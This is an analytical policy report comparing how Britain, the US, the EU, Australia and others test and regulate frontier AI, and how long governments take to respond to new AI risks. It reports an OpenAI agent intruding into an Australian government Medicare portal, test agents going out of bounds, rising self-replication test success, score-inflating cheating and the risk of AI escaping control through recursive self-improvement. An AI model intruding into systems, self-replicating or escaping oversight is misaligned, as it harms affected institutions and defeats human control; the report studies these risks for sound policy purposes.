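Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, argues that outside firms lack the security clearances and capacity to replace a government review. On 10 November he and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced a bill that would make reviews compulsory. Developers would have to give the NSA access to a covered model before release, along with information about its training and safety tests. The NSA would have 30 days to review the model, with a possible 30-day extension, and the developer could generally release it only if it carried out the NSA's recommendations.

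Under the bill, the Commerce Department would write the rules and the NSA would review models. CAISSI, which has done most of the pre-release testing so far, would have no guaranteed role. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. This clause protects companies from endless delay, but an agency with too few testers would lose its veto when it was busiest.

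### The European Union

The European Commission has had the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, and does so through its AI Office. The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Their developers must test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. Developers must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has reached or will reach the threshold.

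The enforcement powers run from mild to severe:

- Under Article 91 the Commission can demand documents and information from a developer.
- Under Article 92 it can evaluate a model if the documents leave its compliance in doubt, or in order to investigate a systemic risk. It can demand access through the model's programming interface or even to the source code, and it can appoint independent experts to do the testing.
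- Under Article 93 it can require the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability or withdraw it from the market.
- Under Article 101 it can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Refusing access for an evaluation is enough to incur a fine.

For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the limit would be €1.5 billion. A developer that refused the Commission access to a model on sale in Europe would be breaking the law.

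The AI Act also gives experts a formal way to warn officials. A scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts advises the AI Office and can send it a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. An alert gives the Commission grounds to evaluate the model, though the Commission need not follow the panel's advice. AISI's directors had no such procedure when they wrote to the Prime Minister in November.

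The AI Office's technical capacity is less impressive than its powers. In 2025 the Commission said the office had more than 125 staff, including lawyers, economists, policy specialists and administrators as well as technologists. The office also has duties besides frontier models. The same year, the Commission sought contractors for about €9 million of technical work on AI safety, including tests for chemical and biological risks, cyber-attack and loss of control. The office therefore expects to buy much of the expertise that AISI employs directly. Contractors can start sooner than recruits, but the office still needs its own experts to judge whether the contractors' tests are good.

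The law is also weaker before a model's release than after it. Most of a developer's duties begin when it puts a model on the EU market, and the Act largely exempts research and development before that. Companies that have signed the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, send the office a report on a model's risks by the time they launch it. Under its voluntary agreements, AISI can get the model itself some days before launch, with the filters off.

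The EU's legal powers would not have applied to Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic did not launch it in Europe. They would matter much more if a developer sold a dangerous model in Europe and refused to fix it.

At the start of December these powers were four months old. The Act encourages officials to talk to a developer before they make formal demands, and an information request normally comes before an evaluation, so a model's withdrawal by then would have been surprising. Politics could cause further delay. The AI Office is part of the Commission, which also negotiates with Washington over trade and wants more investment in European AI. A large fine on an American developer would affect both, and the officials who prepare the case do not make the final decision.

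### Australia

The Australian government announced at the end of 2025 that it would open an AI Safety Institute in early 2026. In *Australia To Establish AI Safety Institute*, a note for clients of the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, Lundie (2025) explained that the institute would work alongside existing regulators. He expected it to help them gain the expertise to test individual AI systems.

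If that happens, the institute could influence companies even though it has no powers of its own, by lending its expertise to bodies that do. For example, a financial regulator that suspects a bank's AI system of misleading customers could ask the institute to test the system, and then use its own powers against the bank. The arrangement would be less useful for a model that no regulated company has adopted yet.

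Kanishka Narayan and Andrew Charlton, Australia's assistant minister for technology, signed an agreement between the institute and AISI in Canberra on 25 May 2026. DSIT's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* describes plans to share information on what frontier models can do, work together on good practice in testing, and possibly exchange staff.

Staff exchanges may be the most valuable part of the agreement. Anyone can download Inspect, but people learn by practice how to draw out a model's full ability or recognise a false success in a transcript, and a new institute has few people to teach them. Britain can offer less help with access to unreleased models, because the agreement covers information and research findings, and developers decide who may test their unreleased models. The Australian government learned in September that an OpenAI model had intruded into one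 of its websites, so it has good reason to want more than second-hand results.

### Other national institutes

Several governments built their institutes out of existing research bodies. Japan opened one in February 2024 inside its Information-technology Promotion Agency. Singapore gave the role to a research centre at Nanyang Technological University, and South Korea placed its institute in a state electronics laboratory. France's INESIA, created in early 2025, coordinates four existing organisations, including the national cyber security agency, and is not a separate legal entity. In January 2025, India announced a network of universities and other partners around a central hub.

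Starting with scientists who are already employed is cheap and quick. Canada, which launched its institute in November 2024, promised C$50 million over five years, or about US$7 million a year, which is less than even CAISSI receives. South Korea has gone furthest in law. Its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, gives its institute a statutory basis, which AISI still lacks.

The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI), one of China's bodies in this field, co-led an international survey for the China-based World Internet Conference. The survey, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), used 22 indicators and public information up to the end of August to examine how well 24 countries had prepared for the risks of frontier AI. Most countries scored relatively well on institutions and organisation, and worse on technical evaluation and on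 checking whether companies comply. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses.

The survey suggests that governments have found it easier to set up an institute than to give it useful work. It relies on what governments have made public, so it may give too much credit for announcements and too little for work done in secret. Its contributors include several Chinese developers, such as Alibaba and Tencent, though that gives them no clear reason to exaggerate other countries' weakness in testing. The report warns against treating its sample as a ranking.

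### The international network

Ten governments and the EU agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to link their work on AI safety, and the institutes first met as a network in San Francisco that November. A member can learn from tests that it lacks the resources to run alone. If the institutes use the same methods, a developer also avoids having to answer the same questions in a different way for each institute.

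Their joint tests have dealt mostly with method. In the first, American, British and Singaporean teams tested Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta, on general knowledge, invented answers and performance in several languages, to see whether they would get comparable results. They found that small differences in the set-up could change a score.

The second exercise, in early 2025, covered ten languages, including Japanese, French, Kiswahili and Telugu. Safeguards tended to work slightly less well in other languages than in English. This matters to countries where most people use AI in other languages, and a developer in San Francisco may not think to test for it. The testers also found that they could not rely on a second model to grade the answers without human review.

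A third exercise, in mid-2025, tested agents for leaks of sensitive information, help with fraud and cyber risks. Agents are harder to compare than chatbots because the steps they take matter as well as the result. Sayash Kapoor, who studies the evaluation of agents, gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books a flight. A tester who checks only whether the booking exists will miss a serious mistake the agent made while booking it. Kapoor said there is still no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world.

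The network has been less useful for early warning. Its first two exercises used models that were already public, so they didn't need a developer's permission, but the public was already exposed to any danger the models posed. Institutes have shared unreleased models in smaller groups. The British and American institutes, for example, tested o1 together in 2024. Developers probably find it easier to trust two governments than ten with a model whose filters are switched off.

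Around the end of 2025, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain and the United States had already dropped "safety" from their own institutes' names. The new name describes the network's joint tests fairly well, and members that disagree about regulation can still cooperate on measurement. It is also clear from the name that the network will not decide what counts as safe enough.

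### Legal power, technical skill and independence

The AI Office has more power and AISI has more skill, but the evidence does not show that a government must choose between the two. AISI became skilled because ministers gave it money, a quick way to hire and a good relationship with developers. The EU could spend more on testers without giving up any of its powers. Three bodies are also too few to separate the effect of their powers from that of their budgets.

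Legal powers and expertise bring different kinds of access. Developers choose to show AISI and CAISI their models early, so these institutes can see more than the AI Office when relations are good, but they may see nothing if a developer or a foreign government objects. Developers must show the AI Office what the law requires, mostly at a later stage, and cannot stop if relations worsen.

None of the three has much independence from politicians. CAISSI has the least power but has suffered the most interference. The White House removed Burns and took control of publication in the months after Mythos Preview, when test results began to matter to national security. This timing suggests that as testers get better at finding serious dangers, governments want more control over who hears about them. AISI's move to the centre of government in July fits this pattern, although Burnham's ministers have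 so far used their control more sparingly.

A law could protect an institute from political interference without giving it any power over developers. Congress could have fixed the director's term and required the centre to publish its main findings by a set date. The White House would then have needed a legal reason to remove Burns, and officials could not have simply ordered the centre not to publish. AISI also lacks this protection and continues to publish because current ministers allow it.

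## How long do governments take to respond to a new AI risk?

A government can lose time noticing a risk, assessing it, deciding what to do, or acting. In May 2026 Jade Leung, then AISI's chief technology officer, said that what kept her up at night was "the relative speed of the technology compared to the institutions like governments", according to The Star, a Malaysian newspaper. Three cases from that year are dated well enough to test her concern. One began with a new model, one with an intrusion into a government website, and one with a warning from AISI's directors. British officials gave advice quickly, but by 4 December neither Britain nor Australia had put a new binding duty on developers in response to any of them.

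### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The AI Security Institute (2026) dated its evaluation of the model's cyber abilities 13 April, six days later. On the eighth day, two ministers warned business leaders in a letter, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026), that new models were becoming capable of "work that previously required rare expertise", such as finding weaknesses in software. Richard Horne, head of the NCSC, made a similar appeal in a letter to the Financial Times, according to techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026).

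The evaluation must have taken longer than six days. According to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that AISI was one of only a handful of organisations with access to Mythos before its release. AISI had therefore noticed the risk, and probably assessed much of it, before the public heard of the model. Without early access, AISI could not simply have started on 7 April, because Anthropic did not put the model on general sale.

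Companies were free to ignore the ministers' letter. By 4 December, 241 days after the announcement, Britain had put no new legal duty on Anthropic or any other developer. The prime minister's office promised on 30 November that the government would pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which will require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours. Ministers had introduced that bill in 2025, before Mythos Preview appeared, so it hardly counts as a response to the model.

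The United States moved faster once it had decided to use its powers. On 12 June, 66 days after the Mythos Preview announcement, the commerce secretary ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users of two newer models. Four days later a peer, apparently referring to this order, told the Lords that Donald Trump had given Anthropic less than 90 minutes. The American order dealt with who could use a model rather than how safe it was, so the two governments were addressing different questions. Still, it suggests that a government can act within hours when it has both a legal power and the will to use it. Most of Britain's delay came at the decision stage, because ministers had still not chosen to legislate for developers.

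### The OpenAI agent in the Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government health website. It reached a portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme.

| Date | Event | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent gains access | 0 |
| August | OpenAI notices | 44 to 74 |
| 10 September | OpenAI reports the intrusion to the government | 84 |
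| 12 October | A parliamentary committee sends early advice to the Prime Minister | 116 |
| 10 November | The government releases a review's recommendations and proposes a law | 145 |

Noticing the problem took longer than any other step completed so far. OpenAI took at least 44 days to notice what its own agent had done, and another 10 to 40 days to tell the government. Australian ministers called the disclosure inadequate, according to *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a client note by the law firm Piper Alderman. Such a long delay in noticing was probably avoidable, since AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic after three days when agents in its own tests went out of bounds in July.

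The review, led by the Prime Minister's department, made 18 recommendations. It asked ministers to consider compulsory reporting of such incidents within a fixed time. If OpenAI had been required to report within 24 hours, the government would have heard between nine and 39 days earlier. This requirement would not have shortened the weeks before OpenAI noticed the intrusion. Better monitoring of agents would have saved more time than faster reporting.

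The government moved fairly quickly once it knew. It took 61 days to hold a review across several agencies, accept the recommendations and announce that it would legislate. The parliamentary committee helped by sending its early advice seven weeks before its full report was due. Piper Alderman pointed out that all six duties the government announced reflect recommendations in that advice. Ministers probably also treat an intrusion into a government website as more urgent than a test result, because an intrusion is a specific event with a victim.

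On 10 November, however, ministers announced only an intention to legislate. They published no draft law, gave no start date and did not say which companies would count as frontier developers. They still have to consult on the details, draft a bill and get it through Parliament. That will very likely take longer than the 84 days it took the government to learn of the risk.

### The letter of 29 November

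AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, sent Burnham a four-page letter about the risk of recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system develops a more capable successor without human involvement, and the successor then does the same. The risk had not yet caused an incident, but the directors wrote that the prospect "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to The Straits Times.

Their evidence came from three years of AISI's research and from data shared by OpenAI, Anthropic and independent researchers. The business site Inc. Russia summarises the main figures in Russian. In August 2026 Claude models did most of the work on 26% of Anthropic's research tasks, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The average OpenAI researcher was directing agents that did almost six eight-hour days' worth of work every day, up from about half a day's worth at the start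 of the year. At OpenAI's list prices, these agents would have cost about twice as much as the researchers' pay, excluding shares, in September. Anthropic had not yet seen AI develop a new model entirely by itself.

The directors argued that automation could become dangerous well before it was complete. If AI systems write more code and run more experiments than people can check, developers will have to leave some of the checking to other AI systems. Any errors those systems miss may then affect the next generation of models. The directors also wrote that no known method fully ensures that models act as their developers intend, according to Head Topics' *KI-Watchdog warnt vor selbstentwickelnden Nachfolgern*, a German news summary.

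According to the letter, developers use their strongest models internally for months before release, and may never release some of them, so outsiders learn late what the models can do. Signs of recursive self-improvement may also become available only after it has begun, as UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee* (2026) reported from Politico's account of the letter. If that is right, a government that waits for clear evidence will start its response too late.

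The directors described themselves as "highly uncertain". They expected that AI's use in research could speed up progress considerably as early as 2027, but did not claim to know when or by how much. Shortages of computing power and new training data could slow progress, as could the models' difficulty in interpreting ambiguous results. The directors also acknowledged that many of the figures were developers' own estimates. OpenAI's figure needs particular care because it measures how much work agents do, not how useful that work is, and may include time spent on experiments that a researcher would have quickly rejected.

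Such figures are hard for Parliament to check. On 5 November ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported METR's finding that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as the year before. Anthropic had given METR access to internal data. On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, asked Anthropic about the parts of METR's report that the company had blacked out. Anthropic replied within a week but refused to supply them, because they could help its competitors. White (2026), in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, accepted on the company's behalf that withholding them made METR's work hard for others to verify.

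#### What happened in the following days

Burnham's public response came within a day. On 30 November he had AISI publish the letter and told the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs, that the world was approaching a dangerous tipping point. He announced the Cabinet committee on AI and set out four principles, which he wants the G20 countries to adopt in a "Manchester Compact":

- people keep control of AI systems and can step in when one goes wrong;
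- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly;
- independent experts can check how developers manage the risks;
- AI benefits the public and stays out of the hands of criminals and other bad actors.

AISI is due to publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. It had already planned to draft voluntary industry standards on monitoring models, managing risks and being open about automated research.

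One day understates the delay, because Burnham knew about AI risks before the letter. By 30 November he had been in office for 133 days. He had acknowledged AI's "risks to national security" in the Commons in September, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. In the week before the letter, a cyber-attack forced the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays state benefits, to take services offline. On 28 November, the day before the date on the letter, Burnham spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and his office said he had also been talking to AISI. Tom Ough, a journalist at UnHerd, thought it took both the attack and the letter to get Burnham "truly exercised" about AI. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (2026) quotes Ough's view that the delay reflects poorly on the Prime Minister.

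Burnham also responded to the attack on the DWP by ordering an investigation and a rapid review of every department's cyber defences. The government will amend the cyber security bill too, but the amendment only commits it to review whether the bill's rules should cover government services, so ministers have put off that decision.

In this case, acting on the risk is the slow step. The leaders' summit at which Burnham hopes to agree the compact takes place on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* (2026). That is about a year after the letter, and Burnham himself said waiting until then would be too late. A G20 agreement would not bind companies unless governments then passed laws to carry it out. It would also need US support, but Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails, according to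 an Associated Press report carried by WSOC-TV (2026).

The same report mentions a quicker change by a developer. On the day Burnham spoke, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was delaying the next stage of its latest model's development by six weeks to strengthen the model's safety. Anthropic could act alone, while Burnham needed other governments to agree.

### How long laws take

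In its manifesto for the July 2024 election, Labour promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models. oliritchie (2026) recalls in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* that the case for regulation then relied heavily on what future models might do, and that the best systems could barely search the web by themselves. Mythos Preview made the case much stronger, but twenty-nine months after the election the government had still not introduced a bill.

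The parliamentary calendar now makes an early bill less likely. Governments usually announce their main bills in the King's Speech, which opens each session of Parliament. The current session began in May 2026, and Mondaq expects the next speech in late 2027 at the earliest. If the AI bill first appears then, its first debate will come more than three years after the promise. Ministers can introduce a bill mid-session if they give it priority, so the calendar explains only part of the delay.

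Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, has introduced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence, which he defines as a system able to seriously damage Britain's security. Bills from individual MPs rarely become law, and this one lacks the government's support.

The European Union passed a law, but slowly. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, the Act came into force in August 2024, and the Commission gained the power to enforce its rules on general-purpose models in August 2026.

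| Stage of the EU AI Act | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiating and passing the law | April 2021 to August 2024 | 3 years 3 months |
| Waiting for the first duties on developers of general-purpose models | August 2024 to August 2025 | 1 year |
| Waiting for the power to enforce those duties | August 2025 to August 2026 | 1 year |

More than a third of the time came after the EU passed its law. Companies needed some of that time to prepare, and the Commission needed some to hire staff and write the detailed guidance. But a country that hopes to regulate quickly has to plan for this stage as well as the votes.

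The EU's slowness had one advantage, because legislators were still negotiating when ChatGPT appeared and could add separate rules for general-purpose models. The Commission's first draft, published 19 months earlier, had none. If the EU had moved faster, it might have passed a law that missed the most capable systems, and would then have had to amend it.

### How far does AI advance during a delay?

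AISI and METR both estimate how quickly the length of tasks that AI models can complete is growing. In December 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months for cyber tasks, which Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* described as similar to METR's findings on software. By February AISI's estimate of the doubling time had fallen to 4.7 months. The strongest models released since then have improved faster still, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (2026).

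METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated that the length of software tasks AI models can complete has doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. The 89-day figure is probably a little too short, because a correction in March reduced the estimated lengths for some recent models by up to 20%. In May, AISI used METR's data to calculate a doubling time of about four months for the length of task that models complete 80% of the time.

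Neither organisation can measure the newest models well. METR considers measurements of time horizons above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and the best models reached that limit in the spring. AISI also has few very long tasks, and cheating can inflate its scores. Four months is a reasonable middle figure, but the true value for late 2026 could be well above or below it.

If a capability doubles every *T* days, then during a delay of *d* days it grows by a factor of

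2^(*d* ÷ *T*).

If the length of task that frontier models can complete doubles every four months (about 122 days), it would have grown about 2.3 times (2^(145/122)) in the 145 days between the intrusion in Australia and the proposed law. If a frontier model could complete a one-hour task on 18 June, a successor would have been able to complete a task of nearly two hours and 20 minutes by 10 November.

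| Delay | Days | Growth if *T* is 8 months | Growth if *T* is 4 months | Growth if *T* is 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's announcement to official advice | 8 | 1.02 | 1.05 | 1.06 |
| Intrusion in Australia to OpenAI's report | 84 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| Intrusion in Australia to the proposed law | 145 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 3.1 |
| Mythos Preview's announcement to 4 December, with no new duty on developers | 241 | 2.0 | 3.9 | 6.5 |
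| AISI's letter to the G20 summit in Manchester | 363 | 2.8 | 7.9 | 17 |

The choice of doubling time hardly matters for a delay of about a week, but it makes a sixfold difference over a year. A single number for the G20 summit would therefore be more precise than the evidence allows.

The formula also gives the time available for a response. To respond before the capability had grown by 10%, ministers would have *T* × log₂(1.1) days, or about 17 days for a doubling time of four months. The open letter on Mythos Preview came well within that deadline. An emergency Act of Parliament might also meet it, but no other law could.

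The doubling time may be getting shorter. METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at "around twice the rate" of March 2024 to October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, with substantial uncertainty. Halving the doubling time would square the growth factor, so growth of 2.3 times over 145 days would become about 5.2 times. However, METR's report on Anthropic used a slightly different measure, and the four-month estimate may already include part of the acceleration.

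The formula has two other weaknesses. Progress comes in jumps when developers release new models, so a government may see no change for two months and then several months' worth in a day. The formula is also unsuitable for very long periods. If capabilities had doubled every four months, models would have improved more than 50,000-fold while the EU was producing an enforceable AI Act. The true figure must be far lower, because progress was slower for most of those years.

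### Why a growing capability is not the same as growing harm

The time horizon measures what a model can do in a test, so a horizon 2.3 times as long does not mean that AI does 2.3 times as much damage. Harm also requires a victim whose defences fail, and either somebody with access to the model who wants to misuse it or a model that misbehaves by itself. When Mythos Preview appeared, the security technologist Bruce Schneier and others cautioned that early claims might overstate the immediate threat. According to The Record, they pointed out that similar warnings had accompanied earlier AI tools.

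A government that looks only at test scores may think a danger is much closer than it is. In AISI's tests of self-replication, the ability of models to copy themselves to other computers, the success rate rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years. Yet in December 2025 AISI thought models were unlikely to manage this in real conditions, partly because they struggled to get hold of new computers and keep access to them. It had no evidence that any model had spontaneously tried to copy itself.

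The biology results are more worrying. AISI found that people without expertise were almost five times as likely to write a workable laboratory plan for recreating a virus with AI models as with only the internet. In other studies, novices completed difficult laboratory tasks with a model's help. These findings make it less reassuring that AI can only supply text. But causing an outbreak would still require materials, equipment and an intention that very few people have.

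A more capable model can also help defenders. Anthropic launched Mythos Preview alongside Project Glasswing, which gave some of the largest technology companies a head start on fixing the weaknesses the model could find, according to Computer Weekly. If companies fix those weaknesses before attackers get a comparable model, successful attacks could fall even as measured capability rises. Only organisations that install the fixes benefit, which is one reason the April advice to businesses was useful even though it was not binding.

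There are signs that harm has begun to catch up. Burnham said the NCSC had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Such attacks have recently targeted the Canadian government and the European Commission as well as the DWP, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* (2026). Burnham gave no breakdown of the reports, though, and victims may simply have become better at recognising when an attack involves AI or more willing to report it. In the DWP case, he inferred the use of AI from the speed and nature of the attack, and investigators had not yet established who was responsible.

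If the November figures are sound, they also show why a quiet period does not prove that ministers have plenty of time. A model that completes 90% of an attack does no damage if it always fails at the end. If a slightly more capable successor completes the whole attack, the harm may rise suddenly.

Governments also have a limited time to respond before open-weight models match the most capable closed ones. AISI found earlier in 2026 that open-weight models trailed closed models by four to seven months in cyber ability. If that gap has held, they reached Mythos Preview's level between early August and early November. Britain's advice reached businesses more than three months before the earlier date, but any law on developers will come after both.

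## Does the need for expertise slow regulation down?

Ministers who legislate late can say that they needed to understand the problem first, and sometimes they are right. If a government regulates a technology it doesn't understand, it may restrict something harmless and miss the real danger. But it may act only after the damage has happened if it waits until it is sure.

A lack of expertise explains little of Britain's delay in 2026. AISI published its assessment of Claude Mythos Preview within days of the announcement, and the slow steps came afterwards. It is harder to judge whether ministers were right to want more evidence before writing a law.

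### Three accounts of the problem

David Collingridge, who studied technology policy at Aston University, described a "dilemma of control" in 1980. He wrote that early in a technology's life, while society can still control it, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify controlling it. By the time those consequences are clear, "control has become costly and slow". *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) recounts his example of the car. In 1908 engineers could easily have changed how cars worked, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution. Today everyone knows about the pollution, but so much else depends on cars that they are hard to change. People also come to depend on a technology. Groups with an interest in keeping it form and obstruct control, according to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a UCLA Law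 Review article.

Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, argues that technologies develop faster and faster while legislatures, regulators and courts are if anything slowing down. As a result, some problems are left with out-of-date rules or none at all. Scholars call this the "pacing problem", which *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) defines as "the structural inability of legal institutions to keep up with technological change". Lawmakers can feel that they have to choose between "reckless action" and "paralysis", words quoted in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026).

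The term "evidence dilemma", which refers to AI in particular, comes from the international survey of AI safety research that governments commissioned after the Bletchley summit. AISI helps to run the survey's secretariat. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that AI systems improve rapidly, but evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed to serious harm.

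Expertise helps most with Collingridge's dilemma, because it lets a government learn about a danger sooner. AISI tries to do this by testing models before release, while developers can still change them. Expertise helps less with the pacing problem, since better tests don't help Parliament pass laws faster. Experts can help with the evidence dilemma by telling ministers how strong the evidence is, but ministers still have to decide whether it is strong enough to act on.

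Croy objects that Collingridge treats knowledge as something a society either lacks or gets too late, when people can predict some of the effects of most technologies. In 1990, for example, they could forecast the effects of electric cars much better than anyone in 1908 could have forecast those of petrol cars. The effects of frontier AI are also partly predictable. AISI can measure whether a model breaks into a simulated network, but nobody can say with any confidence how much crime will follow. A government therefore has to decide how much longer to keep learning before it acts.

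### How long should a government wait?

An example with invented numbers shows what the answer depends on. Suppose that a new kind of AI causes 1 unit of harm a month, and that the harm doubles every four months. A rule would stop it. If the government acts at once, however, it has a 50% chance of choosing the wrong rule, a mistake that would cost 100 units. Study reduces this chance, which after *T* months is

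0.5 × e^(−*T*/τ).

Here τ (tau) measures how slowly the government learns. It is the number of months it takes for the chance of a mistake to fall to about 37% of its earlier level.

After *t* months, harm is running at 2^(*t*/4) units a month. Adding this up over the whole wait, and then adding the chance of a wrong rule times its cost, gives the total cost of waiting *T* months:

*C*(*T*) = (4 ÷ ln 2) × (2^(*T*/4) − 1) + 50 × e^(−*T*/τ).

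A longer wait means more harm but a smaller chance of a mistake. The government should stop waiting when the harm from a little more delay would equal the saving from a little more knowledge:

2^(*T*/4) = (50 ÷ τ) × e^(−*T*/τ).

Taking logarithms of both sides and solving for *T* gives the best wait:

*T* = ln(50 ÷ τ) ÷ (ln 2 ÷ 4 + 1 ÷ τ).

For a slow learner with τ = 6, this is 2.12 ÷ 0.34, or about 6.2 months. The table compares this with other cases.

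| Invented case | Best wait (months) | Harm during the wait | Expected cost of a wrong rule | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow learner (τ = 6) | 6.2 | 11.2 | 17.7 | 28.9 |
| Fast learner (τ = 3) | 5.6 | 9.3 | 7.9 | 17.2 |
| Very slow learner (τ = 20) | 4.1 | 6.0 | 40.7 | 46.7 |
| Slow learner whose chance of a mistake starts at 25% | 4.2 | 6.2 | 12.4 | 18.6 |
| Slow learner, harm stays at 1 a month | 12.7 | 12.7 | 6.0 | 18.7 |

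If harm did not grow, the slow-learning government could justify studying the problem for about a year before acting. Growth halves that time. A government that overlooked the growth and waited 12.7 months would lose about 53 in total, slightly more than the 50 it would expect to lose by acting immediately without studying the problem.

Learning twice as fast shortens the government's best waiting time by only about three weeks, but it cuts total losses by 40%, mostly because the government makes fewer mistakes. Existing expertise saves more time. If the government's experts knew enough to start with a 25% chance of a mistake, it could act two months earlier even if it learned slowly.

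A regulator that learns very slowly should also act early, because it learns so little by waiting. A lack of knowledge is therefore a good reason to delay only if someone is working to reduce it. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) describes a similar result in climate economics. Waiting can be best when people learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, but slow learning and fast-approaching tipping points favour early action.

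The example assumes that a rule takes effect on the day the government chooses it, but harm continues while Parliament debates a law and companies prepare for it. For each month of this delay, the slow learner should decide about half a month earlier. If the delay is longer than about a year, the slow learner should start at once. Most laws take at least that long. The government can also keep learning and amend the bill while it is in Parliament, which strengthens the case for starting early.

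### What the example leaves out

The example assumes that harm stops when the rule takes effect, which would be wrong for an AI system that had permanently escaped human control. A rule can also have permanent costs. *Uncertainty over Uncertainty in Environmental Policy Adoption* (2023) models a government that can neither recover the money it spends on a rule nor reverse the environmental damage it allows by waiting.

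If a harm would be permanent, a government may prefer to cap the risk rather than weigh it against other costs, but a cap also requires knowledge. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) imagines a developer that must keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below about 1%. Developing AI that outperforms top human experts would take it 18 months at full speed, and the government allows only 12 extra months so that a foreign rival doesn't overtake it. Without further safety research, the final model's risk would be 57 times the ceiling. Research must therefore halve the risk almost six times, which would take at least 17 of the 30 months even if the developer used all its computing power for safety.

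If safety research were less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, the developer could not meet both the ceiling and the deadline. Nobody has measured this productivity, so the regulator would have to set the limits without knowing whether anyone could comply. The numbers come from the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, not from data. But the problem they illustrate is real, and better knowledge of safety research would help solve it.

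In the example, the government also learns just by letting time pass. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, distinguish this from learning by doing, which means learning from wider use of a technology. Wider use may reveal effects that no laboratory would find, but it may also spread a dangerous technology that nobody can withdraw. They prove that, in their model, the safest policy is a limit on how fast a company may scale up, which the regulator adjusts as evidence comes in. The regulator doesn't need to know everything the company knows. A company that cares less about the harm than society does will go slower than the limit only if it has a good reason, so the regulator can let it. But the regulator still sets the limit using its own information, and will set it badly if poorly informed.

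People also disagree about what the evidence shows, sometimes because they have an interest in the answer. In 1965, a year after the Surgeon General concluded that smoking causes lung cancer, a cancer doctor told the US Congress to do nothing about smoking "unless it can be supported by reasonably positive evidence". Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) cite this example in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* and fear that calls for "evidence-based" AI policy could delay regulation in the same way. They point out that five of the 17 people who wrote one prominent call had not listed their ties to technology companies.

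Those ties are a reason to read the call with care, but they don't refute it. The call was for strong evidence before "highly committal" policy, which is reasonable because the more harm a mistake would do, the longer it is worth waiting. That is compatible with the view of Casper and colleagues, who want governments to begin with rules that produce evidence, such as requirements for companies to be more open about their models. If a badly designed disclosure rule would do 10 units of harm instead of 100, even the slow learner in the example should introduce it at once.

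Finally, voters are likely to blame a minister for a rule that drives an employer abroad, and less likely to notice harm that an earlier rule would have prevented. Ministers therefore don't try to minimise the total harm to society, and better evidence may do little to change that.

### Covid-19 vaccines in 2020

Expertise made the British government faster at assessing Covid-19 vaccines. A drug company normally finishes its trials and submits all the results together, and the regulator then spends months assessing them. In 2020, scientists at the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) instead carried out rolling reviews, studying each batch of vaccine data as it arrived. By the time Pfizer and BioNTech had the results of their main trial, the MHRA had examined much of the earlier evidence.

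The companies announced their final analysis on 18 November 2020. On 20 November the government formally asked the MHRA to assess the vaccine, and the agency authorised it twelve days later, on 2 December. The US regulator followed on 11 December and the European Commission on 21 December. The EU's medicines agency challenged the MHRA's speed, arguing that its own slower procedure required more evidence and checks.

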